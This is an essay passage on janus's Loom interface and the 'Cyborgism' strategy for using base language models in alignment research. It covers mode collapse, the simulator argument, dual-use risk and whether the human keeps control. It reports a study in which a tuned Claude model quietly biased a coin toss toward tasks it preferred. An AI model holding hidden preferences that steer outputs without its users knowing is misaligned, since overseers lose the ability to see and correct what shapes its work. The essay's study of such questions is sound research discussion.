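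The model was the same before and after the web app, so the improvement must have come from how janus used the model. Being able to choose among a dozen continuations is a plausible cause, but janus was also gaining practice, and nobody else compared the texts.

According to the 2023 testimony, janus generates continuations until one is good enough. Depending on the situation, this takes from fewer than 5 continuations on average to more than 100. The next branch point usually comes within a paragraph. More often than not, janus writes very little by hand, perhaps half a sentence or a single word, and steers mostly by choosing among continuations.

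Choosing among outputs resembles the passive habit that Reynolds and McDonell wanted to discourage, but janus considers it a precise form of control. The user can select for anything that differs between continuations, such as the tone, the facts of an imagined world or the direction of an argument. However, the user can choose only from what the model produces. In janus's experience, a user could control any feature of the text, but only so many at once.

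### What choosing adds and what it costs

Suppose that 5% of a model's continuations are useful and that every continuation is 100 words long. If a user generates *N* continuations independently, the chance that at least one is useful is 1 − 0.95^*N*. The table assumes that the user reads all of them at 250 words a minute.

| Continuations | Chance that at least one is useful | Most information the choice can add | Reading time |
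|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 bits | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 64% | 4.3 bits | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 99% | 6.6 bits | 40 minutes |

The third column measures how much of the result comes from the person. A choice between two equally likely options provides one bit, and a choice among *N* options provides at most log₂ *N* bits, or less if the choice is predictable. For example, if 99 of 100 continuations are gibberish, nearly everyone would pick the remaining one, so the choice gives little information about what this user wanted.

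Reading time grows much faster than the information gained by choosing. Reading 100 continuations instead of 20 takes five times as long and adds only 2.3 bits. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, finds a similar problem with generated images. Its author estimates that one carefully made illustration contained about six times as much information as a careless one but took closer to 100 times the effort. Much of the choosing went into rejecting malformed pictures, which a better model would not have produced.

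The arithmetic also helps to explain why janus branches so often. Someone who reads 20 paragraphs and picks one adds at most 4.3 bits. If they instead pick one of five paragraphs four times, they still read 20 paragraphs but can add as many as 9.3 bits, because they have chosen among 625 possible sequences. But they have to choose each paragraph before seeing where it leads.

One objection to random ideas is that solving a problem may require getting 100 yes-or-no choices right. A person who picks one of five continuations at a time could in principle supply the 100 bits of information this requires in 44 rounds, provided they recognise the right choice at every step.

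That condition is hard to meet in research. Suppose a user generates 100 continuations, recognises all 5 useful ones, and also mistakes one in twenty of the other 95 for useful. They will keep about ten, roughly half of them bad. A reader of fiction can rely on their own taste, but in conceptual alignment research, generating more continuations also produces more wrong ones that sound right.

### Why janus preferred base models

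One reason janus almost always used base models, such as the original GPT-3 (known as davinci), was that their outputs varied enough to make choosing among them worthwhile. Another was that tuned models are trained to respond to instructions or questions, while janus usually wanted the model to continue a story, a comment thread or a manual. *Cyborgism* also makes a safety argument for leaving models untuned.

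In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002, the tuned version that Ought used in some of its experiments. When the prompt was "Are bugs real?", davinci produced many different responses. The tuned model nearly always responded that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. When the prompt requested a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slightly higher one for 42. The tuned model gave one number a much higher probability than the rest, usually 97, 33 or 42, depending on the prompt's wording.

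Steering it was also difficult. In one test, janus inserted a new claim midway through the answer about bugs: some people believe in them because they naively take shadows for substance. The model adapted its next few words to this, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which left the matter to each individual. A Loom user who picked a different branch would have reached the same ending.

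Some people suggested raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative has 0.9%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.9, the most likely token falls to 56%, the sensible alternative rises to only 5%, and the nonsensical tokens rise to a combined 39%. When janus tried this on the question about bugs, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers quickly became incoherent.

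At first janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. But OpenAI turned out not to have trained text-davinci-002 this way. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and models trained with RLHF sometimes produce more varied outputs than base models. Janus corrected the post. The observations about text-davinci-002 still stood, though not for every prompt. When janus had the models imitate a Python program that generates random numbers, text-davinci-002's numbers were more random than davinci's.

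Less variety can be an advantage in an assistant. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, most users would want it to answer "probably" every time, not "yes" in 80% of cases and "no" in the rest. But this lack of variety is a handicap for someone who wants to see many possibilities.

### What later research found about variety

Later studies confirm that tuning usually reduces variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with four tuned versions. Asked for random numbers from 0 to 10, the tuned versions heavily favoured 7. The models also played hide-and-seek against an opponent that had access to their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. The larger base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds and the best tuned version in 53.1%. A perfectly random player would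 escape in about 85%.

West and Potts also asked people to compare short poems on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and readers tended to rank its poems low when asked which they preferred. The originality result is encouraging for Loom, since a user cares more about the best poem than the typical one, but each model contributed only five poems per topic.

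The loss of variety from tuning grows with model size, at least in fiction. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories beginning "Once upon a time". They used another model to label features such as the genre, location and main character's name, and measured how much the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Tuned models' stories were still less varied than base models' when the tuned models were asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories at once.

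Springer and colleagues also found a way to preserve most of the variety. They attached short descriptions of the content to the texts in the base model's training data, then tuned the model without changing how it chose these descriptions. This closed about 85% of the gap for a fairly small model writing stories. If the method works with larger models, users may no longer have to give up variety to get a tuned model.

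*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Across 15 tasks, two fully tuned versions kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%, so reinforcement learning need not destroy variety. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 7 completely different ones, while 16 from a tuned version were about as varied as 2 or 3. The tuned versions used a wider range of words, however, so a Loom user might see five paragraphs that look different but mean much the same thing.

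But a language model acting as judge rated the tuned stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. On some tasks, tuning had also mainly removed wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs in one programming test, the loss of variety was less than 10% as large, though in a test of following instructions it was still 83% as large. They also cite a study by Shypula and others in which tuned models produced more varied high-quality outputs than base models did.

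The prompt also affects how varied a base model's outputs are. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models to complete metaphors. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, one base model completed 87% of its metaphors with a river. Giving the models three well-known metaphors as examples had a similar effect.

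Fortier and colleagues conclude that base models already contain these preferences and that tuning reveals and strengthens them. They tested this by adding unusual metaphors to a model's tuning data. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still preferred to compare it to a river, and it adopted the sandwich only after five to seven copies of the example. The experiments covered metaphors on only five topics, but they suggest that base models do not produce varied outputs under all conditions. They also suggest that janus may have helped preserve variety by embedding questions in stories and comment threads instead of asking an assistant.

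Janus was therefore right that tuned models usually offer less to choose from, but a base model is not always the better choice. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a tuned model always gives the same answer to a given question, and that this answer is useful for 40% of questions. Generating more answers would not help. A base model whose continuations are useful 5% of the time has a 23% chance of producing at least one useful continuation in 5 attempts, 40% in 10 and 64% in 20. Someone willing to read only a few outputs is better off with the tuned model, while someone who reads dozens may do better with the base model.

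### How much Loom helped alignment research

Janus used GPT-3 to draft posts from outlines, write imaginary comments on those drafts, and discuss ideas with simulated alignment researchers, but wrote that it had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and contributing directly is hard for anyone. GPT-3 was not quite strong enough to help much with technical work such as formalising ideas.

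There was a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already suggested it to janus days, weeks or months earlier. Janus considered this basically true. This may be partly because thousands of pages of generated text are likely to contain something similar to almost any later idea. If GPT-3's suggestions were as good as the collaborator's, the hard part was recognising which ones were worth pursuing, and generating more continuations would not have solved that.

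Janus valued the indirect benefits more. Months of close use led to the ideas in *Simulators*, an essay arguing that a base model is best understood as a simulator that continues text in line with its training data and can imitate many characters without having goals of its own. GPT-3 did not help much with writing the essay itself. Janus also expected the skill of steering GPT-3 to carry over to stronger models that could contribute more to research.

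Close use also helped janus notice unexpected behaviour, such as the narrow range of answers text-davinci-002 gave. A single reply that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real might seem odd, but a reader who sees many replies side by side notices that they are nearly identical. The later studies confirmed the general pattern, but janus got the cause wrong and told dozens of people over several months that RLHF was responsible.

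It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Loom. Janus used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months, some of that before Loom existed. In 2020, janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers), two years before the technique became widely known. But according to janus, other heavy GPT-3 users had also discovered it early.

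## The cyborgism proposal and its claim that the human alone steers

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, an independent AI safety researcher, published *Cyborgism* with janus, which turned janus's way of working with GPT-3 into a research strategy. Connor Leahy of Conjecture had coined the name. A cyborg in this sense is a person who works so closely with a language model that its output becomes part of their own thinking, while every goal still comes from the person.

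Dupuis and janus were responding to OpenAI's plan to hand most alignment research to AI. They compared the usual way of thinking about automation to the first cars, which were carriages with an engine in place of the horse. In the same way, people took the existing research process and looked for places where a model could replace a researcher. Their own argument runs roughly like this:

1. Unless people coordinate to prevent it, humanity will eventually lose control of its future to one or more powerful autonomous agents.
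2. Base models are simulators, not agents, and have no goals of their own.
3. Base models lack goals, coherence over long stretches of work, a grip on the real situation, and reliability. A dangerous agent would need all of these.
4. Anyone who trains a model to have them brings the dangerous agent closer, and also removes much of what makes a base model useful.
5. A person already has them and can supply them while working with the model.
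6. If only the person has goals, only the person steers.

Dupuis and janus conclude that alignment researchers should leave base models as they are, build more tools like Loom, and practise until they can steer a model precisely.

They also argue that these flaws make a model a poor substitute for a researcher, and that a model may already be close to dangerous by the time it no longer has them. A field that waits for automated researchers might therefore get a great deal of help, but only for a short time before the danger arrives. People who learn to use flawed models can benefit from them throughout the period before that.

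### Why a base model might have no goals

The claim that base models are simulators comes from *Simulators*, an essay janus published in September 2022. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* (2023) explains that it mattered to people in the field because theorists had spent the 2010s arguing about which of several imagined kinds of AI would be safest, and janus argued that GPT was none of them.

*Simulators* separates the model from the characters and events in the text it produces. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Everything a student does in an exam obeys those laws, but a failing grade reflects only the student's knowledge. Similarly, GPT-3 can write a villain's plan and then the hero's plan to stop it without sharing either character's goal. The characters' goals last only as long as the scene.

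The reason to expect this is how developers train base models. At each step in a text, the model's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next, so the penalty is small when *p* is close to 1. The model's predictions never change the text that comes next, so it can't reduce later penalties by influencing events now.

Suppose that 70% of stories with a certain opening end happily, and that a single token decides the ending. A model that gives the happy ending a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gave the happy ending 99%, its average penalty would be 1.39, so training would correct the bias. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can teach a system to bring about particular outcomes.

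*Cyborgism* relies on this when it claims that a base model never makes a less accurate prediction in order to steer the text. A footnote adds that the model may still think ahead. For example, working out how the second line of a rhyming couplet will end may help it predict the first.

This argument applies to the model, not to the characters it simulates. Janus accepts that a base model can simulate agents with any goals, and may do so very competently. If the prompt is the start of a con artist's letter, the model may write a persuasive ending. The argument is also based on what training rewards, and a network could in principle pick up other tendencies during training.

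Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the word "simulator" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product and has to predict the primes must factor it, which is far harder. To predict a person's mistakes, a model also has to understand that person very well, and it need not be like them, just as an actress who plays a fool need not be one. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if such models came to think the way humans do.

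Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought this showed less than the title claimed. One pointed out that training a system to predict doesn't settle what the trained system is. Another said that people use "GPT" for two different things, one of which is rightly called a simulator. *Simulators* itself distinguishes the network, which only predicts, from the loop that turns its predictions into text.

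Yudkowsky's point doesn't affect the claim about goals, but it makes the human's position less comfortable, because the person may be steering a model that works in unfamiliar ways and is more capable than any character it writes.

Later evidence supports the claim that base models have no preferences of their own, at least in one kind of test. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a coin-toss experiment at Anthropic. In one version, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that heads means working out a probability with dice and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than its own.

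The tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The team ran 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked and swapping which task went with heads. The tuned model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it liked. Its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

As Dupuis and janus had warned, training a model to be an assistant gave it preferences that affected text it was not writing as the assistant. The preference in this example is good, but a Loom user would have had no obvious sign that the coin was biased.

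However, Marks and colleagues found that tuned models usually behave like base models when the text is not a conversation. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, the model continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file. They think an AI assistant is largely a character that the model has learned to simulate, but leave open whether tuned models also have goals beyond that character's.

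### Turning weaknesses into strengths

*Cyborgism* presents each missing trait as an advantage for a person who is willing to steer:

| Trait of a base model | Problem for an automated researcher | Use for a person who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the text lead to very different results | It doesn't return to its goal after a disturbance | The person can redirect it easily, since nothing pulls it back |
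| It has only a limited stretch of text to work with | It loses the thread of a long project | The person can replace the text and get a fresh look at the problem |
| It has no fixed place in the world, and can't tell the date unless the text gives it | Its plans may not fit the real situation | It can reason as many different characters, or from assumptions that are false |
| Its outputs vary greatly in quality | Nobody can rely on any one output | The person can generate many outputs and keep the best |

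The last row shows the trade-off that Loom users face. A base model's typical output may be worse than a tuned model's while the best of its many outputs is better. A researcher looking for one good idea can discard the rest, but a company with millions of users has to care about the worst answers.

The model also has advantages unrelated to its flaws. It was trained on more text than any person has read, can do tedious work without tiring, and can write many texts in parallel. A user can also save the text that got good results from a model and reuse it later, which people can't do with a productive state of mind. Dupuis and janus suggest reversing the usual roles, with the model as an erratic genius and the human as the research assistant who keeps it on task.

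They thought alignment researchers could accept this because the researchers had no public product to protect. OpenAI had to prevent its models from producing offensive text, since one bad answer could make the news. A commenter replied that some of these problems are more than bad publicity. If a model states that men are doctors and women are nurses without being asked to play a character who believes it, the model has learned something false about the world, and a researcher has reason to distrust its other output too. This criticism is fair, especially for a method that uses the model to generate ideas nobody has checked yet.

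### Why systems that only obey or only answer are no way out

Someone who fears autonomous agents might prefer to build a more limited system. *Janus' Simulators* describes two kinds that theorists had discussed. A genie follows an order, such as writing an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle only answers questions, such as how best to stop global warming.

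Dupuis and janus object to the research needed to build a genie or oracle, and leave open whether the finished system would be safer than an agent. A genie needs all the skills of an agent and differs mainly in stopping once it has carried out its order. Developers who can build a genie that carries out any order well have already done most of the work of building an agent.

An oracle seems more modest, but *Cyborgism* argues that it needs the same missing traits:

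- **Goals:** A correct answer is only one of many ways a document that begins with a question could continue, so developers have to make the model try to answer.
- **Coherence:** Hard questions require the system to split them into smaller ones and reason through many steps without getting lost.
- **Grounding:** The system needs current facts about the real world.
- **Reliability:** An oracle that often makes mistakes is of little use.

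"Cyborgism" concludes that an oracle looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. By this standard, Ought's work on Elicit was also risky, because Ought trained models to answer questions accurately and found ways to combine many small answers into a large one.

The argument is stronger for some of these traits than for others. Teaching a model to pursue an answer through many steps probably helps people build agents. But Dupuis and janus themselves cite Wikipedia as something that can become more accurate and complete without becoming more like an agent. Better facts and fewer mistakes would help a dangerous agent, but they can also make almost any other system more useful without giving it goals.

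### The longer-term plan

Dupuis and janus also imagined a much closer connection between person and model, called a "neocortex prosthesis" after the part of the brain involved in reasoning and language. Their idea is that the brain, like GPT, learns mostly by prediction, and that people already use it as a simulator when they imagine what a friend would advise or how a plan might fail. The post says that its author knows very little about the brain, and that the most tenuous claim is that the brain and GPT are similar types of system.

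The plan has five steps, which become increasingly strange. People would first learn to use GPT as they use their own imagination, and then build tools that make this quicker. Next, they would train models on records of how each person works, so that each model fits its user better. People could then share their personal models and so connect their minds. Finally, brain recordings and eye tracking would give the models more information than typed text can.

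The third step is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because it involves training the model to be more useful to its user. A footnote concedes that careless work of this kind could turn into ordinary capabilities research. Janus's wish list includes collecting human feedback and training on it. One commenter worried about the effects of talking to language models for hours. Another replied that base models had never learned from the effects of their output on people, but admitted that this reassurance might not cover the proposals to train on feedback.

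Some of the nearer-term ideas fit the argument better. For instance, a tool could show how quickly the network settles on its prediction, which might indicate how easy the prediction was. It could also show whether the model is using distant parts of the text or only the last few words. Both would give the person more information about the model they are steering without changing it.

### Three ways it could fail

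*Cyborgism* is unusually open about how the strategy could fail or do harm. Most simply, it might not help enough to matter. Most of the evidence was anecdotal, and much of it came from janus. Dupuis and janus thought that speeding up researchers' existing work would have limited benefits. They hoped instead for kinds of thinking that neither people nor models could do alone, but didn't know whether this was possible. They also feared they would spend too long building useless tools if they lost touch with the intended users.

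Another danger is that the researchers end up building agents after all, because most ways of making a system more useful also give it more to decide. The post illustrates this with a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and the precision of its launcher, but can't predict every gust of wind, which limits the missile's accuracy. An onboard computer that corrects the course removes this limit. Handing over a little of the steering gains a lot of accuracy, which makes it tempting to hand over more.

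A tool like Loom could develop the same way. Someone who picks one of five continuations hundreds of times leaves a record of what they wanted. A program that learned from this record could make the choices automatically and save hours of reading, but the program would then be steering, using a copy of the person's preferences. Elicit's founders expected their own product to go through roughly this change. Dupuis and janus recognized the temptation to automate these choices, but their only safeguards were constant vigilance and choosing directions where the trade-off is obvious. They also warned against clever excuses, because a system that does what an agent would do is probably an agent, even if its developers used no reinforcement learning and a person approves each action.

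Dupuis and janus worried most about dual use, which they called the weakest link in their case, but they saw some reason for hope in how capabilities and alignment research differ. Capabilities research gets quick results from experiments and advances largely by trial and error, while alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, so a tool for exploring vague concepts might help alignment more. But if capabilities researchers have made so much progress without understanding much about intelligence, they might also gain a great deal from a tool that improves their thinking. Dupuis and janus advised people to assume that anything they developed would have dual use.

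"Cyborgism" suggested keeping the tools within the alignment field through soft barriers, such as avoiding public demonstrations and releasing only tools that take practice to use. It acknowledged that these barriers would probably weaken as the tools improved. Few outsiders will bother to learn a method that makes alignment researchers 10% faster, but capabilities researchers have good reason to learn one that offers a fivefold speedup, so the barriers work best for the least useful tools.

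The discussion below the post shows how weak these barriers were. A reader who had tried Loom and found it frustrating asked for a demonstration. Someone replied with a link to a series of videos, adding that the public version was old and hard to use and that newer versions were not publicly available.

For stronger tools, Dupuis and janus proposed secrecy, restricted access and a willingness to shut the project down. But one group's caution doesn't stop another group from releasing a harmful tool. Suppose ten groups each consider releasing the same harmful tool, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is known as the unilateralist's curse, and Dupuis and janus describe it as a problem for everyone who tries to speed up alignment research.

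### Whether the person is really in control

The safety of the approach depends on its claim that the human is in control. *Cyborgism* describes thinking as a journey in which most steps follow from habit and association, while a person's preferences intervene at critical points. Many such interventions in the same direction can determine where the journey ends, even though each achieves little alone. In a cyborg, the model may take most of the steps, but only the person has preferences that connect them. The post therefore says that the person is in control because "the human is the only one steering", not merely because they are the most powerful part.

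The machine learning researcher David Krueger began a comment thread with what he considered the most fundamental objection, that "we don't know how to say whether a person retains control". Dupuis agreed that this was important and asked whether Krueger worried more about cyborgs than about other systems that include a person. Dupuis said the whole point was to find out how to build systems where the human remains fully in control, so answering Krueger's question was critical to success.

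That reply is honest, but it treats a premise of the argument as an open research question. The post says that intuitions about agency are not well understood, and that people might accidentally build systems in which the human is not the source of agency. Until someone finds a better test, the approach relies on its users' judgement.

Others in the thread disagreed about how serious this was. One thought that a passive model posed no more of an alignment risk than any other technology, and worried only about dual use. Another thought that the person could be in control, the machine could be in control, or the outcome could be something in between, and that only the first was likely to be aligned enough. Someone replied that the third might involve less a struggle for power than a new set of goals that neither the person nor the model had before. The same commenter still thought this problem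 was in many ways easier than aligning an AI, because it would develop gradually. A person reads and thinks at a limited speed, so a cyborg without an AI agent in it can't suddenly become vastly more capable.

In a longer comment, one reader praised the proposal and thought the claim that "the human is doing the steering" captured an important truth, but considered it false if "stated unconditionally". Some of the steering happens within the steps the model takes, because characters in the text sometimes pursue goals and the human values in the training data influence what those characters do. The commenter wanted people to find out how serious these exceptions were and whether they would grow as models improved, but expected cyborgism to strengthen human control for at least a decade.

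A bias in a model's output is different from a goal. Base models have biases too, such as the preference for comparing time to a river. Suppose each paragraph moves an argument one step towards a conclusion or one step away from it. If the direction is random, the argument will typically be about 30 steps from where it began after 900 paragraphs. If 55% of the paragraphs move it towards the conclusion, it will be 90 steps closer on average. A small bias can therefore move a long text far towards a conclusion, even if the model has no goal of reaching it.

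A person can correct this drift if they notice it. With a 55% bias, at least one of five continuations will go the other way about 95% of the time, but with a 99% bias this happens only about 5% of the time. The tuned model that janus tested on the question about bugs was worse still, since it returned to the same closing sentence even after janus changed the text. With base models, the person usually has another direction to choose, which gives them real control, but they also have to know which direction they want.

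Stories can also have a direction that no character intends. Marks and colleagues give the example of a helpful AI assistant in a story about a good character becoming corrupted. The assistant doesn't plan to go wrong, but the plot leads there because similar stories in the training data do. This applies directly to Janus, who often embedded alignment ideas in stories and comment threads. An alignment idea in a story about reckless scientists might fail because the plot calls for a disaster, and the researcher would learn nothing about whether the idea was sound.

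A tool can misdirect research by being better at some things than others. In an exchange with janus in 2022, before the post appeared, a commenter imagined a tool that makes work ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to a solution. A researcher who still spends half their time on the useful directions gets twice as much useful work done, but the other half now seems far more productive. If they respond by cutting the useful share from 50% to 20%, they do 0.4 units of useful work, compared with 0.5 without the tool.

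Janus called such concerns extremely valid and didn't think anyone could give clear arguments that this would not happen. But Janus replied that any research method can have this effect, and that people should allow for the tool's speed when they judge what it produces. Janus also wanted tool-builders and users to work closely together, and preferably to be the same people, so that they would notice problems early. This would help, but alignment researchers would still often be unable to tell for years whether a direction was useful.

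Even if the person did all the steering, that would only guarantee that the goals were human. One commenter noted that people with great power tend to go somewhat crazy, and thought that keeping a powerful cyborg from doing something insane might be as hard as aligning an AI.

### Immersion

Some readers were more worried about how the work affects the person doing it. A commenter called Flipnash had used a similar method, storing the branches of text in git, a version-control program. Flipnash described a state in which the user stops noticing any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. In that state, what the characters say can hurt, and the model can produce any text with a probability above zero. It also tends to continue negative thoughts. Flipnash had lost sleep and advised others to rest, steer the text towards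 solutions, and leave any branch that leads to despair.

Janus knew this state well and had designed interfaces to produce it, because a good interface should be "invisible". Janus found that seeing many continuations at once gave some protection. A cruel remark has less force when the next branch contains a kind one, since the reader can see how arbitrary both are. An ordinary chat window shows one character giving one reply, so it is easier to forget that the character could have said something else. Still, things that felt true sometimes affected janus.

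Another commenter thought that talking to a language model for several hours at a time seemed dangerous. Janus reported doing so for hundreds of hours without apparent harm, but joked about having been strange to begin with. Janus still thought that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs. When someone warned that people might use simulated worlds to escape from the real one, janus said the field would have to rely on people who cared more about solving alignment than about escaping. Janus expected most of them to stay on course, partly because the experience was disturbing as well as fun and constantly reminded them why alignment mattered.

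This evidence comes from a few people describing themselves, and they disagree. One reader said they had never felt more like themselves than when mixing their thoughts with an AI's. They may have been in control, but someone whose goals had slowly changed might feel the same. In the 2022 exchange, janus acknowledged that people might feel the AI was improving their thinking when it wasn't making them more productive.

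The more effective the method becomes, the harder it also is to check that the human is in control. In Krueger's thread, one participant wanted a clean, well-understood interface between person and machine, so that people could tell what each had contributed. Cyborgism aims for the opposite, with the person steering the model as if it were part of their own mind. Janus avoided any fixed boundary between the person's words and the model's. Loom's saved tree could help, because it records which branches the person rejected and someone else could review it later. But it doesn't record the reasons for those choices, and few people would read 10,000 pages to check whether a colleague's judgement had drifted.

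### Which parts of the argument hold up

The claim that base models have no persistent goals of their own has held up fairly well, if it refers to the model and not to the characters it simulates. Experiments now support the claim that tuning can introduce hidden preferences. These are good reasons to prefer a base model for exploring a question without an assistant's preferences influencing the result.

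The argument that such training shortens the time left is weaker as advice to a small field. When the post appeared, ChatGPT had been public for more than two months, and companies had strong commercial reasons to make models more reliable and better at long tasks. If a few hundred alignment researchers had avoided adding to this work, they would have delayed it very little, and they could have been worse off for giving up tools that everyone else was using. *Cyborgism* partly allows for this by accepting in a footnote that tuned models will probably remain useful to people who interact with them as agents.

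The claim that only the human steers is false if taken absolutely, but a base model usually doesn't resist when a person changes direction. This makes it safer to work with than an agent that pursues its own goals, but it doesn't protect the person from bias, a misleading plot or their own enthusiasm.

When LessWrong's editors selected the post as recommended reading, their curator gave another reason to keep a person at the centre. The curator wrote that "use AIs to help solve alignment" covers several very different strategies. A plan to build an AI that solves alignment obscures the hard part, because someone first has to make that AI trustworthy. With a tool that extends human thinking, as a calculator does, the difficulty stays obvious because people still have to solve the problem themselves. The curator called this the "less doomed" strategy. The calculator comparison is generous,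 because people can check a calculator's answers but often can't check a model's ideas. Even so, a researcher who recognises a base model's idea as bad has lost only some time, whereas a mistake in handing alignment research over to an AI could leave people relying on an AI they can't trust.

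## What became of cyborgism after 2023

Steering a base model takes practice, so in 2023 Dupuis and janus began teaching other people to do it. Dupuis led a team of 11 at that year's AI Safety Camp, with help from four outside collaborators. They used Loom with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model trained on both ordinary text and computer code. AI Safety Camp (2023) lists six projects:

- Scaffold, an imitation of the Alignment Forum where researchers could see what comments GPT would write on a post they were considering
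- Cyberduck, an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian that asked users questions to get them thinking and looked up related passages in a collection of alignment texts
- a program that searched through possible continuations for a path towards an objective set by the user, judging by how close the texts were in meaning
- a way of blending the outputs of several models, so that a large model could benefit from the fine-tuning of a small one
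- an experiment in writing with heavy use of GPT, which produced an introductory guide and a philosophical essay
- an essay on collective identity, written for an alignment contest

The user would still have set the objective, but the search program would have picked some of the branches. Dupuis and janus had warned that it would be tempting to hand over such choices.

It is unclear how well any of these tools worked, or whether anyone outside the team used them. Dupuis fell ill at the start of the camp and often had other commitments. In a report written mostly by GPT-4, a tuned model, the team said it understood language models better after the camp and had many new ideas for interfaces.

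That summer, Dupuis and janus were also among the 15 mentors at MATS, the mentoring programme where Thibodeau had trained. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 60 people took part in the main research phase, and that one workshop taught them to explore base models with Loom. MATS did not divide places evenly among mentors, so these figures don't show how many participants worked on cyborgism, nor do they show what those participants produced.

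In a comment on the programme, MATS named cyborgism as one of several emerging agendas it had supported, though this support was not a judgement that the method worked. MATS backed speculative work mainly for its "exploration value", meaning that such work might lead to a new approach to the problem even if most of it failed.

### Trying the method on a philosophical question

The guide, *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), was meant for people who knew little about language models. A camp participant who writes as ukc10014 published it with Dupuis and another co-author. They conceded that cyborgism might have a high alignment tax, because a person working with a base model would be the bottleneck and could be much less productive than an autonomous agent.

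*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)*, by ukc10014, is the most detailed account of someone using the method. The task was to write a reply to a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, which asks whether an AI that doesn't share human goals might still be a good successor to humanity. One of Christiano's ideas was to simulate a civilisation, see whether it turned out to be kind, and perhaps hand over the real world to it. Replying to the essay was a fair test of cyborgism, since Dupuis and janus had hoped the method would help most with vague, philosophical questions.

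The experiment used code-davinci-002 to explore the topic and GPT-4 for most of the rest:

| Task | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest questions and points of view | code-davinci-002 | It produced varied and useful ideas but invented some of the authors and works it cited |
| Break the essay into questions and smaller questions | GPT-4 | Many were useful, but none was surprising after what the base model had produced |
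| Summarise two books by the philosopher Derek Parfit | GPT-4 | The summaries seemed passable, but ukc10014 didn't know the books well enough to judge |
| Explain unclear points in the essay | GPT-4 | It did this better than expected |
| Draft and revise the reply | GPT-4 | The results were mixed and took many rounds of work |

Getting good ideas from the base model took some skill. At first, ukc10014 asked it to continue the discussion in Christiano's voice, but it sometimes repeated itself or lapsed into parody. Simulating a panel of thinkers from different fields added other perspectives.

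Generating many short continuations also worked better than following one branch for thousands of words. In a long branch, the original question dropped out of the text the model could process, and the model began to respond mostly to its own earlier output. Choosing a continuation at every paragraph gives the user more control, but this is of little use if the text is no longer about the question.

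ukc10014 still had to plan the argument, as the models were not much help with its overall direction. GPT-4 tended to agree with whatever ukc10014 suggested instead of challenging it. When given the whole draft and a new source, it mostly summarised the source. It was more useful when asked about one section at a time, but then ukc10014 had to read pages of output, check them for made-up material, decide whether they improved the draft, and make sure the whole draft was still coherent.

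ukc10014 concluded that the person had to do most of the reasoning, and that using a model would probably not be worth the cost until the models and the tools around them were much better. It wasn't clear whether current models reduced a researcher's workload, increased their confusion, or both. This is one person's experience with one essay, and ukc10014 said it was not a rigorous study. But it came from someone who had trained in the method and wanted it to work. It agrees with janus's own report that GPT-3 had been of little direct help with alignment research.

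The division of labour also differed from the one in *Cyborgism*. ukc10014 used the base model mainly at the start, to find ideas, and then switched to a tuned model that could stay on topic. Each model partly made up for a weakness in the other.

### Pantheon and the move away from base models

In July 2024, Dupuis and the software engineer Sofia Vanhanen released Pantheon, a new interface they had built as part of the cyborgism project. With most AI tools, a person prompts the model to do some mental work. *Pantheon Interface* describes the opposite arrangement, in which AI characters called daemons prompt the person to think:

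1. The user types their thoughts one at a time, as if writing a diary.
2. The program picks a daemon at random to respond to a thought, unless the user has asked for a particular one.
3. A chat model, following the daemon's instructions, writes a long list of possible comments and then narrows it down in several hidden steps.
4. The final comment or question appears beside the user's text. The user can respond to it or simply keep writing.

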